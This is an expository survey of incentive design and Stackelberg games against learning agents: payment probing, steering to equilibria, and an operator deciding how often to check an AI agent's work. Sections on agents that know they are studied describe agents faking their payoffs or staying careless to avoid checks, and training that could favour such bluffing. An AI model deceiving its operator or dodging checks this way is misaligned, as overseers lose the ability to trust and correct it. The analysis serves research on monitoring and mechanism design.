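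A leader that wants each agent to send 6 requests, however this affects them, can't use the cancellation. It can use an even simpler rule and raise an agent's charge while the agent sends more than 6 requests and lower it while the agent sends fewer. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, prove that a rule of this type reaches the target even when the agents affect one another. The conditions are similar: a single equilibrium, agents that adapt faster than the charges, and a rough idea of the range in which the right charges lie. The leader's objective also can't include the payments. A leader that cares how much it pays, or wants to predict how agents will respond to a new charge, still needs estimates of their preferences.

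To charge agents for harm, the leader has to observe how much each agent does and know how much harm a little more would cause. This is realistic when delays build up gradually, because a platform can count requests and measure how response times rise with load. It is much less realistic for a sudden outage like GitHub's in August 2026. One more request may do almost no measurable harm until just before the outage, so a charge based on that harm would stay close to zero until it was too late.

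## When behaviour does not reveal the agent's goal

Probing works when the leader can pay or charge agents for their actions. But some leaders can change only their own behaviour, such as how often they check an agent's work, and hope to learn the agent's goal from how it reacts.

Suppose that in each round an operator decides whether to check an agent's work, and the agent works either carefully or carelessly. If the operator checks, it loses whatever the work was worth to it. The operator doesn't know which of two agents it faces.

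| | Operator gets | Agent that minds checks gets | Agent that ignores checks gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, careful work | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Check, careless work | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No check, careful work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No check, careless work | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent minds checks, the operator should check half the time. Careful and careless work then both earn the agent 0.5, and if it breaks the tie by working carefully, the operator averages 0.5 per round. An agent that ignores checks is careless whether or not it is checked, so the operator should never check it and gets 0.1 per round. The operator's Stackelberg payoffs are therefore 0.5 with the first agent and 0.1 with the second.

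### What the leader can secure when it knows the payoffs

An operator that knows it faces the agent that minds checks need not rely on the tie. Deng and colleagues prove their guarantee against no-regret learners by mixing the leader's ideal plan with a little of a second plan that makes the desired action strictly better for the learner. Here the operator could follow its ideal plan 90% of the time and always check in the other 10%, so that it checks 55% of the time overall. Careful work then earns the agent 0.55 and careless work 0.45. If the agent's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, it can be careless in at most 1,000 of them, and the operator gets at least 4,095 out of an ideal 5,000. If the operator checked 51% of the time, it would give up less per round, but the agent could be careless in half the rounds, and the guarantee would fall to 2,695.

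In the long run the operator can't average more than 0.5 here, because the agent has only two actions. Deng and colleagues show that the Stackelberg payoff is also the most the leader can average in the long run if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero. Outside these cases the leader can sometimes get more. In their example, the learner has three actions and favours whichever has done best so far. With one small payoff set to 0.1, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

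| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg payoff is 0 per round, but it can average 0.9 by playing Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. During the first half the learner settles on Left, whose cumulative payoff reaches 500. Bottom brings that total back to 0 in another 500 rounds, and the learner switches to Right, whose total is still 0. Middle would earn the learner more in every round of the second half, but its total starts that half at −5,000 and doesn't catch up until the end. So the learner plays Right for about 4,500 rounds. It has no regret, since no single action would have earned it more than it got. Its swap regret is large, because playing Middle each time it chose Right would have earned it 4,500 more.

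*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) finds a similar weakness in learners that use upper confidence bounds, a standard method that tries the action with the highest plausible payoff. The leader rewards one action until its average payoff looks good, then switches to behaviour that benefits the leader and makes that action a poor choice for the learner. The proof covers only games that meet several conditions. Learners with low swap regret eventually resist this manipulation, but *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the leader's advantage can take a very long time to disappear. It adds that games with private information or several stages require stronger protection.

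In all these results the leader knows the learner's payoffs.

### Two agents that behave alike

The game with checks comes from *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025), which presents it only as tables of payoffs. The paper uses it to prove that a leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't be sure of getting its Stackelberg payoff, even if it knows that it faces a no-regret learner and that only two sets of payoffs are possible. For every leader strategy, some no-regret learner makes the leader's shortfall grow in proportion to the number of rounds in at least one of the two games.

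In the proof, both agents are always careless. This is the best choice in every round for the agent that ignores checks, and a good choice for the agent that minds them as long as checks are rare. If the operator checks 1,000 rounds out of 10,000, the second agent earns 9,000 by always being careless, whereas it would have earned 1,000 by always being careful. Its regret is −8,000, so it can stay careless even when it is checked. The operator sees the same behaviour from both agents, so it must treat them the same way.

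Whatever the operator does, it does badly with one of the two agents. If it checks a fixed share of the rounds, it wastes 0.1 on each check of the agent that ignores checks. If that share shrinks towards zero, it gets only about 0.1 per round from the agent that minds checks, when it could have had almost 0.5. To deter that agent from carelessness, the operator would have to check more than half the time, which is too wasteful when it doesn't know which agent it has.

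An agent that was always careless would have high regret against an operator that checked constantly. In the proof, the agent therefore tracks how much the operator has lost through checking and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm if the total passes a threshold. The threshold is high enough that an operator that does well against an always-careless agent will rarely reach it, but low enough that the agent's average regret still shrinks towards zero.

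This learner is tailored to the leader's strategy, which limits what the theorem implies about ordinary agents. If the operator checked the first 100 rounds, an agent that minds checks and runs Multiplicative Weights would reveal that it minds them, because care would quickly build up a better record of payoffs. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on low regret alone. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also point out that an operator that knew which game it was in could steer the agent in either one, so the obstacle is learning the payoffs rather than steering.

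In larger games, it can still be hard to infer even an ordinary learner's goal from its behaviour. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes games, found by William Brown and colleagues, in which a leader needs exponentially many rounds to learn its best commitment against some learners that favour the actions with the best past results. Against learners with low swap regret, it needs only polynomially many. A leader can instead settle for a commitment that small changes don't improve. Under certain conditions, the time needed to find one is manageable in large games if the accuracy is fixed, but it grows exponentially as the leader demands more accuracy.

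*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) studies a leader that meets a different agent in each round, drawn at random from an unknown mix of types, each of which simply best-responds. If the leader knows nothing about the types' payoffs and sees only the agents' actions, no algorithm can guarantee that the leader's average shortfall shrinks to zero.

### Why payments get round the obstacle

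The theorem doesn't contradict the previous section's result that a leader can learn any no-regret agent's preferences by paying it. With payments, the operator can directly change what the agent earns from each way of working, whereas in the game with checks it can make carelessness less attractive only by checking more.

Suppose the operator checks every round and runs the payment procedure, which lowers the payment for whatever the agent does. If the agent is always careless, the payment for careless work drops to 0 and the payment for careful work rises to 2. An agent that minds checks would then give up 3 in every round, and one that ignores them would give up 1.9. Neither agent can keep its regret low while always working carelessly. The payments instead settle where careful and careless work are worth the same to the agent, and these payments differ between the two agents.

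The two results also count the leader's losses differently. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar count every round in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg payoff. The payment procedure costs about 1 per round plus the cost of the checks, so the operator must eventually stop learning and use what it has learned. A short learning phase works only if the agent has low regret within that phase. An agent that needs low regret only over all the rounds together could go through the phase without responding to the payments, just as it can with the checks. Yorulmaz and Başar avoid this by starting each learning phase in a fresh context. They then steer the agents with payments that average almost nothing per round, although the total may keep growing.

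### What the leader needs to know

A leader that can't pay needs to know how the agent would respond to each thing the leader might do, but not the agent's exact payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar divide the leader's possible mixes of actions into best-response regions, one for each of the agent's actions. For the agent that minds checks, care is the best response if the operator checks at least half the time, and carelessness is best if the operator checks at most half the time. The regions stay the same if the agent's payoffs are replaced with strategically equivalent ones or all multiplied by the same positive number.

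The best commitment usually lies on the edge of a region, where the agent is indifferent. A leader that has only estimated the edge could easily end up on the wrong side, so it should commit to a point some way inside the region. If the operator knows that the edge lies somewhere between checking 45% and 52% of the time, it might check 57% of the time. It then gets 0.43 per round from careful work, compared with the ideal 0.5.

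If the estimates are rough, a leader that is too pessimistic may find that the safe part of an action's region is empty even though the region exists. The leader should give up on the action only if the region is empty even on the most generous reading of the estimates.

Suppose that the edge of each safe region is at most $d_1$ away from the true edge, and that each safe region stays at least $d_2$ away from the regions of other actions. If the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $f(T)$, the leader's total shortfall is at most of order

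$$\frac{f(T)}{d_2}+d_1T .$$

The first term covers rounds in which the agent makes mistakes, and the second covers what the leader loses by being cautious. A leader that knows the regions accurately can balance the two by shrinking its margin over time, which brings the total down to order $\sqrt{T f(T)}$. No strategy can do much better in general. For an agent whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$, halving the leader's average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds, not counting the time needed to learn the regions.

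To find the regions, the leader needs some knowledge of how the agent learns. For example, the agent may follow an ascent rule, which means it always shifts towards something that would have done better against the leader's latest move, unless it was already doing its best. The agent in the impossibility proof breaks this rule because it stays careless after a check. If the agent has only two actions, the direction of its shift shows which is the best response. If the operator checks 75% of the time and the agent becomes more likely to be careful, the edge must lie below 75%. The operator can safely find the edge by binary search because the agent reacts to the latest round rather than its accumulated record. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar leave open whether a similar search works for agents with more than two actions.

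If the leader knows the exact update rule, it can measure payoff differences and not just their direction. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show this for mirror ascent, a family of learning rules that includes Multiplicative Weights. Write $y_t$ for the agent's probability of working carefully in round $t$ and $\Delta$ for how much more it would have earned that way. Under Multiplicative Weights with step size $\eta$,

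$$\frac{y_{t+1}}{1-y_{t+1}}=\frac{y_t}{1-y_t}\,e^{\eta\Delta}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, a single check raises the odds of careful work by about 10.5% if the agent minds checks and lowers them by 1% if it doesn't. When the updates are noisy, the leader repeats each of its actions many times and averages the results.

The leader needs the step size to estimate $\Delta$, but an error that scales every estimate equally doesn't move the regions. For example, if it assumes 0.1 and the step size is always 0.2, all its estimates are doubled. The error matters when the step size changes between measurements. Suppose the operator measures the agent's response to checks while $\eta$ is 0.1, and its response to their absence after $\eta$ has fallen to 0.05. If the operator assumes 0.1 throughout, it will put the edge at 33% checks instead of 50%. Even if it adds a margin of 5 percentage points, it will check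 too rarely, so the agent will be careless and the operator will get about 0.06 per round instead of 0.45.

Both methods also assume that the leader sees the agent's probability of choosing each action. An operator usually sees only what the agent did, so it would have to estimate a 1% change in the odds from a long series of choices while the agent keeps learning.

Knowing more about the agent's regret over shorter periods would also help. The impossibility proof relies on an agent whose regret is low overall but can be high during a long series of checks. If the agent must have low regret in every sufficiently long stretch of rounds, it can't ignore such a series. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar cite a result by Brown and colleagues that a leader can learn to steer such agents.

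The leader might instead start from a prediction, such as a simulator of the agent. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a good enough simulator can reduce the number of rounds from exponential to polynomial in many games. But "good enough" means that the best commitment against the simulator is also nearly the best against the real agent, which comes close to assuming that the leader already has the commitment it is trying to find.

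When the leader can't be sure a prediction about the agent is right, it wants to earn nearly its Stackelberg payoff if the prediction is right and still have low regret if it is wrong. Handina and colleagues show that this is possible when each side has two actions and the agent has low regret in every long stretch. For example, if the agent is predicted to switch actions at a check rate of 50%, the operator can try 45% and 55% for long enough to see whether the agent responds differently. They also prove that in larger games no method achieves both goals against every no-regret learner. In some games, confirming a prediction takes about as many rounds as learning without one.

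### Agents that know they are being studied

The careless agent in the proof doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, but it would benefit from deception. If the operator knew that the agent cared about checks, the operator would check it about half the time, and the agent would earn about 0.5 per round. By behaving like an agent that ignores checks, it avoids them and earns 1 per round.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) contains an example with the same arithmetic as the server example. The agent gains $D=0.2$ more from method A than from method B, and the leader gains 1 from B. If the agent responds honestly, the leader learns to offer just over 0.2 and keeps almost 0.8. If the agent always responds as though $D$ were 0.9, the leader learns to offer about 0.9 and keeps about 0.1.

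The agent loses little by pretending. A leader that searches by halving the range offers 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the agent turns down all three, losing 0.3, 0.55 and 0.675, or about 1.5 in total. It then earns 0.7 more per round than an honest agent would, so it recovers the loss within three rounds.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that an agent that knows the leader's payoffs can use fake payoffs of its own to bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the agent does. The agent can compute suitable fake payoffs efficiently. In the server example, the maximin payoff is 0 because the agent can always refuse. In the game with checks it is 0.1, which is what the operator gets from the agent that pretends to ignore checks.

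Checking the agent's behaviour for consistency doesn't reveal its goal, because the agent can act exactly as if it had different payoffs. At most, a leader might notice responses that no set of payoffs could produce. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) points out that the agent could also randomise its answers to hide its preferences.

If the leader knows which types of agent are possible, it can make imitation less attractive. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one. A type A poacher gains 3 from an unguarded area 1 but only 1/3 from an unguarded area 2. A type B poacher gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains about 1 from catching a poacher and loses 1 otherwise.

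If the ranger knows the poacher is type A, it should guard area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then earns 0 and the ranger earns 0.5. Against a known type B, the ranger should split its time equally and earns 0. A type-A poacher that behaves like type B therefore makes the ranger split its time equally, attacks area 1 and earns 1, while the ranger's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.

The ranger's best reply is to guard area 1 very slightly more than half the time against any poacher who behaves like type B. A real type B then prefers to attack area 2. A type-A poacher imitating type B would also have to attack area 2, where it expects to lose, so it does better by behaving as type A. If the two types are equally common, this change raises the ranger's average payoff from 0 to 0.2475.

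Finding such policies is hard in general. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best policy in every game. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may choose its strategy for each type at random and considers only policies that make honesty the best choice for every type. The leader still needs a complete list of possible types, which an operator facing other companies' agents is unlikely to have.

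Other work asks how the damage depends on the amount of deception. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader that estimates a single hidden number $\zeta$ from noisy observations of the agent's actions. The agent would like the leader to believe something else. With one choice of payoffs, an agent whose number is 1 would prefer the leader to think it is 3. The agent can depart from its immediate best response, but the expected sum of its squared departures, suitably scaled, can't exceed a budget $C_T$. The leader's worst-case total loss is then of order

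$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,T\}\}.$$

Against an honest agent, the leader loses only about $\log T$, because of noise. If the agent distorts its actions by a fixed amount every round, the leader keeps losing a fixed amount every round. The lower limit on the loss again comes from imitation, because if the leader could accurately tell two similar types apart, one would gain by copying the other. The leader can achieve the best possible rate with a simple averaging rule, without knowing $C_T$.

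Deception can even help a leader whose estimates are already poor. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader's estimate averages 0.46 when the true value is 1. An agent that wants the leader to believe the value is 3 pushes the estimate up, which brings it closer to the truth. But the leader's loss falls by only about 0.3% when the budget is very small, and it rises when the budget is larger.

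### Waiting before using what the agent reveals

As the previous section showed, a bluff can stop paying if the leader waits before acting on what it sees. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, work out how long the wait has to be. They assume that the agent values each round at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and that it can gain at most 1 per round. If nothing the agent does now affects the leader's behaviour for $D$ rounds (here $D$ is a delay), misleading the leader can bring it at most

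$$\gamma^{D}+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent won't give up more than this amount today. A delay of $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ rounds is enough to keep the amount below $\varepsilon$. The table shows the delays for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and how long ten successive offers would take if the leader waited the full delay after each.

| Value of the next round relative to this one | Delay | Time for ten offers |
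|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 rounds | 700 rounds |
| 0.99 | 922 rounds | 9,220 rounds |
| 0.999 | 11,513 rounds | 115,130 rounds |

The agent may still answer wrongly when it has less than $\varepsilon$ at stake, so the leader has to allow for small errors. A refusal of 0.5 shows only that the agent's threshold is above 0.49. This matters little in the server example, but in games with many actions a small error can put the leader in the wrong best-response region. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore combine the delay with search methods that tolerate errors near the edges of the regions. For a defender with $n$ targets, their method needs roughly $n$ observations. The best earlier method needed about $n^3$, even against an attacker that always best-responds.

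The leader can also use the time it spends waiting. The simplest approach runs $D$ copies of the learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the leader's total loss by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues do better by choosing actions in batches and looking at the responses only after each batch is finished. With this method, when a seller is learning what price to charge, the buyer's patience adds a term of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ to the loss instead of multiplying it.

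In some games the leader doesn't need to know $\gamma$. It can run several versions of the search with longer and longer delays and keep only the possibilities that all of them allow, though this brings back a multiplied loss. The agent must still believe that the leader will wait. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that holds the data back. A platform could publish a rule that each quarter's prices depend only on data from before the previous quarter, but agents would have to trust it not to look at newer data.

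### Which AI agents discount the future

The usual reason for discounting future rounds is that the agent may leave. If it has a 10% chance of leaving after each round, it should value the next round at 90% of this one. An AI agent fits this assumption when its owner uses a service for a few jobs and may then move to a competitor. An agent that handles each job separately, keeps no memory and has no instructions about future prices needs no delay, because nothing it does is aimed at later rounds. If everyone pays the same price and a small customer's refusals barely change it, that customer also has little reason to bluff, even if it is patient.

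The assumption fits poorly when an agent acts often for an owner that intends to stay. Companies discount by the year, but an agent may deal with a platform every minute. If the owner values next year at 90% of this year, the delay formula gives about 190 years for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Even if the owner has a 10% chance of leaving each day, the delay is about 134 days. These delays are long enough to deter any bluff that loses the agent more than 0.01. A platform that tolerated larger errors could wait less, but raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 shortens the second delay only to about 112 days.

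Running many copies of an agent also makes deception more valuable. If one copy's refusal gets a better offer for 1,000 copies, the possible gain is 1,000 times as large, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the delay has to rise from 70 to 139 rounds.

Training could also produce a patient agent without anyone planning it. If a developer trains an agent on its total reward over long runs, and the leader probes the agent during those runs, the training will favour refusals that lead to better offers later. The no-regret learners in the impossibility theorem don't discount future rounds either, since their regret counts every round equally. Delay therefore doesn't protect a leader against the agent that sits through its checks. To find out whether that agent dislikes the checks, the operator would have to check often enough and long enough to give an agent that dislikes them a strong reason to be careful,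 or reward the agent for showing what it prefers.

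## Paying agents toward a chosen equilibrium

Agents can get stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for all of them, as when both agents in the retry example keep retrying. To move them out of it, a leader needs to protect whichever agent changes first against loss. This protection costs the leader almost nothing once all the agents have changed.

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. They can catch a stag only together, and it is worth 1 to each. A hare is worth 0.5, and a hunter can catch one alone. Someone who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

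Suppose a leader promises to pay 0.55 to a hunter who hunts stag alone, and 0.05 to each hunter if both hunt stag. A hunter's payoffs are then as follows:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag, without the promise | 1 | 0 |
| Hunt stag, with the promise | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Hunt hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hunting stag is now the better choice whatever the partner does, so both agents hunt stag and the leader pays each of them 0.05. A flat bonus for hunting stag would have to be more than 0.5 to have the same effect, and the leader would have to pay it to both hunters every time.

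The leader could drop the 0.05 payment here, since a hunter with a partner already prefers stag. The payment matters in games where the chosen equilibrium leaves some agent indifferent.

### Promises that never fall due

In *K-Implementation* (2011, first version 2003), Monderer and Tennenholtz work out what such promises cost in general. Their leader can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the agents do. It can't fine agents, forbid actions or change the rules. They assume only that no agent picks an action if another is always at least as good and sometimes better.

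If $U_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, $z$ is the outcome the leader wants and $z_{-i}$ is the other agents' part in it, the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\bigl[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z)\bigr].$$

Each term is the most that agent $i$ could gain by abandoning $z$ while the others stick to it. In an equilibrium nobody can gain this way, so the cost is zero. Conversely, any single outcome that a leader can bring about for free is an equilibrium. To get one hunter to choose stag and the other hare, the leader would have to pay each of them 0.5 every time.

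In one of their examples, two agents choose between a fast server and a slow one. The fast server is worth 6 and the slow one 4 to an agent using it alone, and sharing a server halves its value to each agent. The leader wants the agents on different servers. It promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast server, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does best on the fast server and agent 2 on the slow one, whatever the other does. They therefore choose different servers, and the leader pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

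Promises this generous are risky if the agents can make side deals, a problem that Monderer and Tennenholtz leave for later work. The two agents earn 10 between them on separate servers. If both choose the fast server, they earn 6 plus another 10 from the leader, for a total of 16. A company that ran both agents could do this without a deal. The leader can prevent this by promising slightly more than 1 to agent 1 and slightly more than 4 to agent 2. Each agent's best choice stays the same, but choosing the same server now earns them little more than 8 in total. However, the leader has to know the agents' payoffs to set promises this precisely.

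Hidden preferences can also make an equilibrium impossible to secure at any price. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe an agent that is one of two types. The leader wants the first type to choose action U and the second to choose action D, whatever the other agent does. In one situation, the first type would need to be paid at least 7 more for U than for D, and the second at least 1 more for D than for U. The leader can't tell the types apart, so it has to offer both the same payments, and no payments satisfy both conditions.

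### Agents that learn from what they receive

If agents read a promise of payment and believe it, the leader may never have to pay them. No-regret learners instead learn about the incentive by receiving payments, so the leader has to keep paying until they have learned.

Suppose both hunters use Multiplicative Weights with a step size of 0.1 and start out hunting hare 90% of the time. Without payments, they would settle on hare. The leader promises 1 to a hunter who hunts stag alone and nothing otherwise, so stag is worth 1 whatever the partner does. The odds that a hunter chooses hare then fall by about 5% per round, and after 100 rounds each hunts hare about 6% of the time. Each hunter collects about 18 from the leader in total. With a step size of 0.01, they would learn more slowly and each would collect about 180.

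*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies what a leader can achieve if it knows only that the agents have low regret. The paper first proves that no fixed total budget, however large, is enough to steer all such agents.

The stag hunt shows why. Suppose the leader has 10 to spend, and the hunters choose hare whenever that is an equilibrium under the current offers. The leader can break this equilibrium only by promising one of them more than 0.5 for hunting stag alone. That hunter switches to stag, but its partner keeps hunting hare. The leader can afford this fewer than 20 times. The partner has a fixed amount of regret from those rounds, which a no-regret learner can have over a long enough run. Once the money is gone, both hunt hare forever. These hunters are contrived, and the pair using Multiplicative Weights with a step size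 of 0.1 would have needed only about 36 in total. But a leader that can't see the learning rule doesn't know which pair it has.

The leader can succeed if its total spending may grow, even if its average payment per round shrinks to zero. When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Zhang, Farina and colleagues use the rule

$$p_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if every agent takes its target action}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ does but some other agent does not}\\ 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ does not.}\end{cases}$$

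The 1 covers the most an agent could lose because of the others' choices, so the target action is always better than any other by at least $\alpha$. Each time the agent deviates from it, the agent's regret grows by at least $\alpha$.

A large $\alpha$ makes departures rare, but the leader pays it in every round. With two agents whose regret averages at most $r$ per round, each departs in at most a share $r/\alpha$ of the rounds. The average payment to an agent is therefore at most

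$$\alpha+\frac{r}{\alpha},$$

which is smallest at $\alpha=\sqrt r$. If regret is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, then $r=0.01$, the best $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the average payment is at most 0.2. If regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, it is at most 10,000 over 100 million rounds, and the average payment falls to 0.02. The limit on each agent's total has meanwhile risen from 2,000 to 2 million.

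The leader can pay much less if agents clearly prefer the target once everyone has reached it. In the stag hunt, it can set $\alpha$ to zero when both hunt stag and promise 1 to a lone stag hunter. Choosing hare then lowers a hunter's payoff by 0.5 each time, so a hunter with a regret of 100 can choose it at most 200 times. The leader pays a hunter only when the other chooses hare, so each receives at most 200 over the 10,000 rounds, or 0.02 per round.

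### When the leader sees only what happened

In a game with several steps, an agent's strategy includes what it would do in situations that never arise. A leader can sometimes see the whole strategy, for instance if users submit programs and the leader runs them. Payments with a fixed upper limit are then enough to steer agents to the chosen equilibrium, as in one-step games. The leader compensates each agent for the effects of the others' deviations from the equilibrium, so that the agent faces the same choice as if the others were following it, and adds a small bonus if the agent plays its own equilibrium strategy.

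Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on payments works for every game when an outsider sees only the path of play, as is usually the case. Their proof uses a larger stag hunt with $n$ agents. Each round is one of $n+1$ equally likely cases. In $n$ of them, one agent acts alone and gets 0.5 for hare or nothing for stag. In the remaining case, the agents move in turn, starting with one picked at random. The first to choose hare ends the hunt, and nobody gets anything. If all choose stag, each gets 1. An agent can't tell which case it is in when it chooses.

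Suppose everyone hunts hare. An agent that switches to stag loses 0.5 whenever it acts alone. The leader could pay it for hunting stag in those cases, but the agent acts alone just as often once everybody hunts stag, so the payments would never stop. The leader could otherwise pay only when the agent moves first in the group hunt and chooses stag, and the next agent chooses hare. This happens only $1/n$ times as often as the agent acts alone, so the leader would have to pay more than $n/2$ each time, which is 1.5 with three agents and 500 with a thousand.

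The leader can steer the agents if the limit on payments can rise with the length of the run. It pays everyone a small amount $\alpha$ if all stay on target, and pays a large amount to those still on target if anyone departs. The proven rate is very slow. To guarantee an average payment of at most 0.1 in a game with ten possible endings, the theorem requires about $1.7\times10^{19}$ rounds and single payments of about 1,600, assuming regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Zhang, Farina and colleagues didn't try to tighten these constants, and used much milder settings in their experiments.

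The experiments covered four games: three-player poker with a tiny deck, a smuggler bargaining with a sheriff over bribes, Battleship on two-by-two grids, and two drivers competing for passengers. The agents learned with CFR+, an algorithm that minimises regret in games with several steps. The leader first computed the equilibrium with the highest total payoff or, in poker, the one best for the first player. It then let the agents play ten rounds without payments before steering them.

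Steering moved the agents towards the leader's objective in all four games and for every kind of equilibrium tested. In most cases, a payment limit of 8 or less was enough to bring them exactly to the equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. The tests multiplied the limit by 1, 2, 4 and 8, and higher limits made the agents converge faster but cost more. These results suggest that the enormous payments in the theorem are rarely necessary. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar agents, because every agent used the same algorithm and the leader knew all the payoffs.

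### Equilibria that need recommendations

Some equilibria require agents to choose at random. Suppose two agents each gain 1 if they pick the same server and lose 1 if they pick different ones, and a third agent loses 10 if they match. If the first two always match, the three agents get $-8$ in total. If the first two each pick at random, which is also an equilibrium, the average total is $-5$.

Payments alone can't reliably steer agents to the random equilibrium at a vanishing average cost. The first two agents may keep matching as long as matching is an equilibrium. To break both matching equilibria, the leader has to promise more than 2 for choosing differently, and the agents then choose differently often enough that the leader has to keep paying.

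Recommendations solve this problem. The leader privately tosses a coin for each agent, tells it which server to use and offers a small bonus for obeying. An agent told to use server A still considers the other equally likely to be on either server, so it loses nothing by obeying and earns the bonus. The leader also promises a larger payment to an agent that obeys when the other doesn't. The recommendations must stay private, because an agent that saw the other's recommendation would match it.

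Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that promises and private recommendations can bring about any correlated equilibrium of a one-step game at no cost, if agents avoid dominated strategies. Zhang, Farina and colleagues extend this to no-regret learners and to games with several steps. They also give a method that lets a leader who knows the agents' payoffs compute the best equilibrium while steering agents toward it.

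The table compares the rates when the agents' regret grows as $\sqrt T$.

| What the leader sees | Is the target known at the start? | Limit on a single payment | Average payment | Increase in rounds needed to halve the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a one-step game, or whole strategies | Yes | Fixed | $T^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| Only the path of play, over several steps | Yes | Grows as $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
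| Actions in a one-step game, or whole strategies | No | Fixed | $T^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Only the path of play, over several steps | No | Open problem | Open problem | Open problem |

### Steering without knowing the payoffs

The payment rule for one-step games doesn't include the agents' utilities, so the leader only needs to know the range of the payoffs and that its target is an equilibrium. If the target is not an equilibrium, the leader will notice from how much it has to pay.

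Suppose the second hunter dislikes stag and gets only 0.4 from a shared one. Under the original promises, it would get 0.45 for joining the hunt and 0.5 for hare, so it hunts hare. The first hunter still goes after stag, and the leader owes it 0.55 every round instead of the 0.05 the leader expected to pay each hunter. The leader can fix this by paying the second hunter slightly more than 0.1 for joining, but it will have to keep doing so permanently.

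Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the leader values the result. To study this choice, Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who also showed how to learn utilities through payments, define a correlated equilibrium with payments. This is a combination of recommendations and payments under which each agent does best by obeying if the others obey. The leader wants the one that maximises its own payoff minus what it pays.

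In the best such equilibrium for the server example, the leader pays the agent 0.3 for method B in every round. If the leader pays nothing in equilibrium, the definition reduces to that of an ordinary correlated equilibrium. A leader that knows the game can compute the best combination with a linear program.

Payments can work better when they depend on the leader's recommendation as well as on what the agents do. Suppose agent 1 gains 1 if the two agents use different servers, agent 2 gains 1 if they use the same one, and the leader can't allow both to use server X. The leader picks at random among the other three combinations and tells each agent which server to use. If agent 2 is told to use X, it can infer that agent 1 is on Y and would rather use Y too. The leader therefore pays agent 2 1 for obeying, which happens a third of the time and costs 0.33 per round on average. If the leader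 paid agent 2 whenever it used X and agent 1 used Y, regardless of the recommendation, agent 2 would also be tempted to use X when told to use Y. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that no scheme that ignores the recommendation does as well.

If the leader doesn't know the utilities, it first estimates them to within $\varepsilon$ by probing. It then computes the best equilibrium of the estimated game and steers the agents to it with these payments:

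- If everyone obeys, each agent gets its planned payment plus $2\varepsilon+\rho$.
- If an agent obeys but someone else doesn't, the agent gets 2.
- An agent that disobeys gets nothing.

The $2\varepsilon$ is a safety margin, because the estimated utilities of obeying and disobeying may each be off by $\varepsilon$, so their difference may be off by $2\varepsilon$. The $\rho$ gives a learner a definite reason to obey. If the leader estimates that the server agent needs 0.3, with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.05$, it should offer $0.3+0.04+0.05=0.39$.

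In the best correlated equilibrium with payments, the leader gets some amount $F^*$ per round. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that this procedure earns the leader at least $F^*$ per round, minus a shortfall of order $T^{-1/4}$, and that against some no-regret learners, even a leader that knows the game can't average more than $F^*$ plus an amount that shrinks to zero. So in the worst case, not knowing the agents' utilities doesn't lower the long-run average payoff the leader can achieve.

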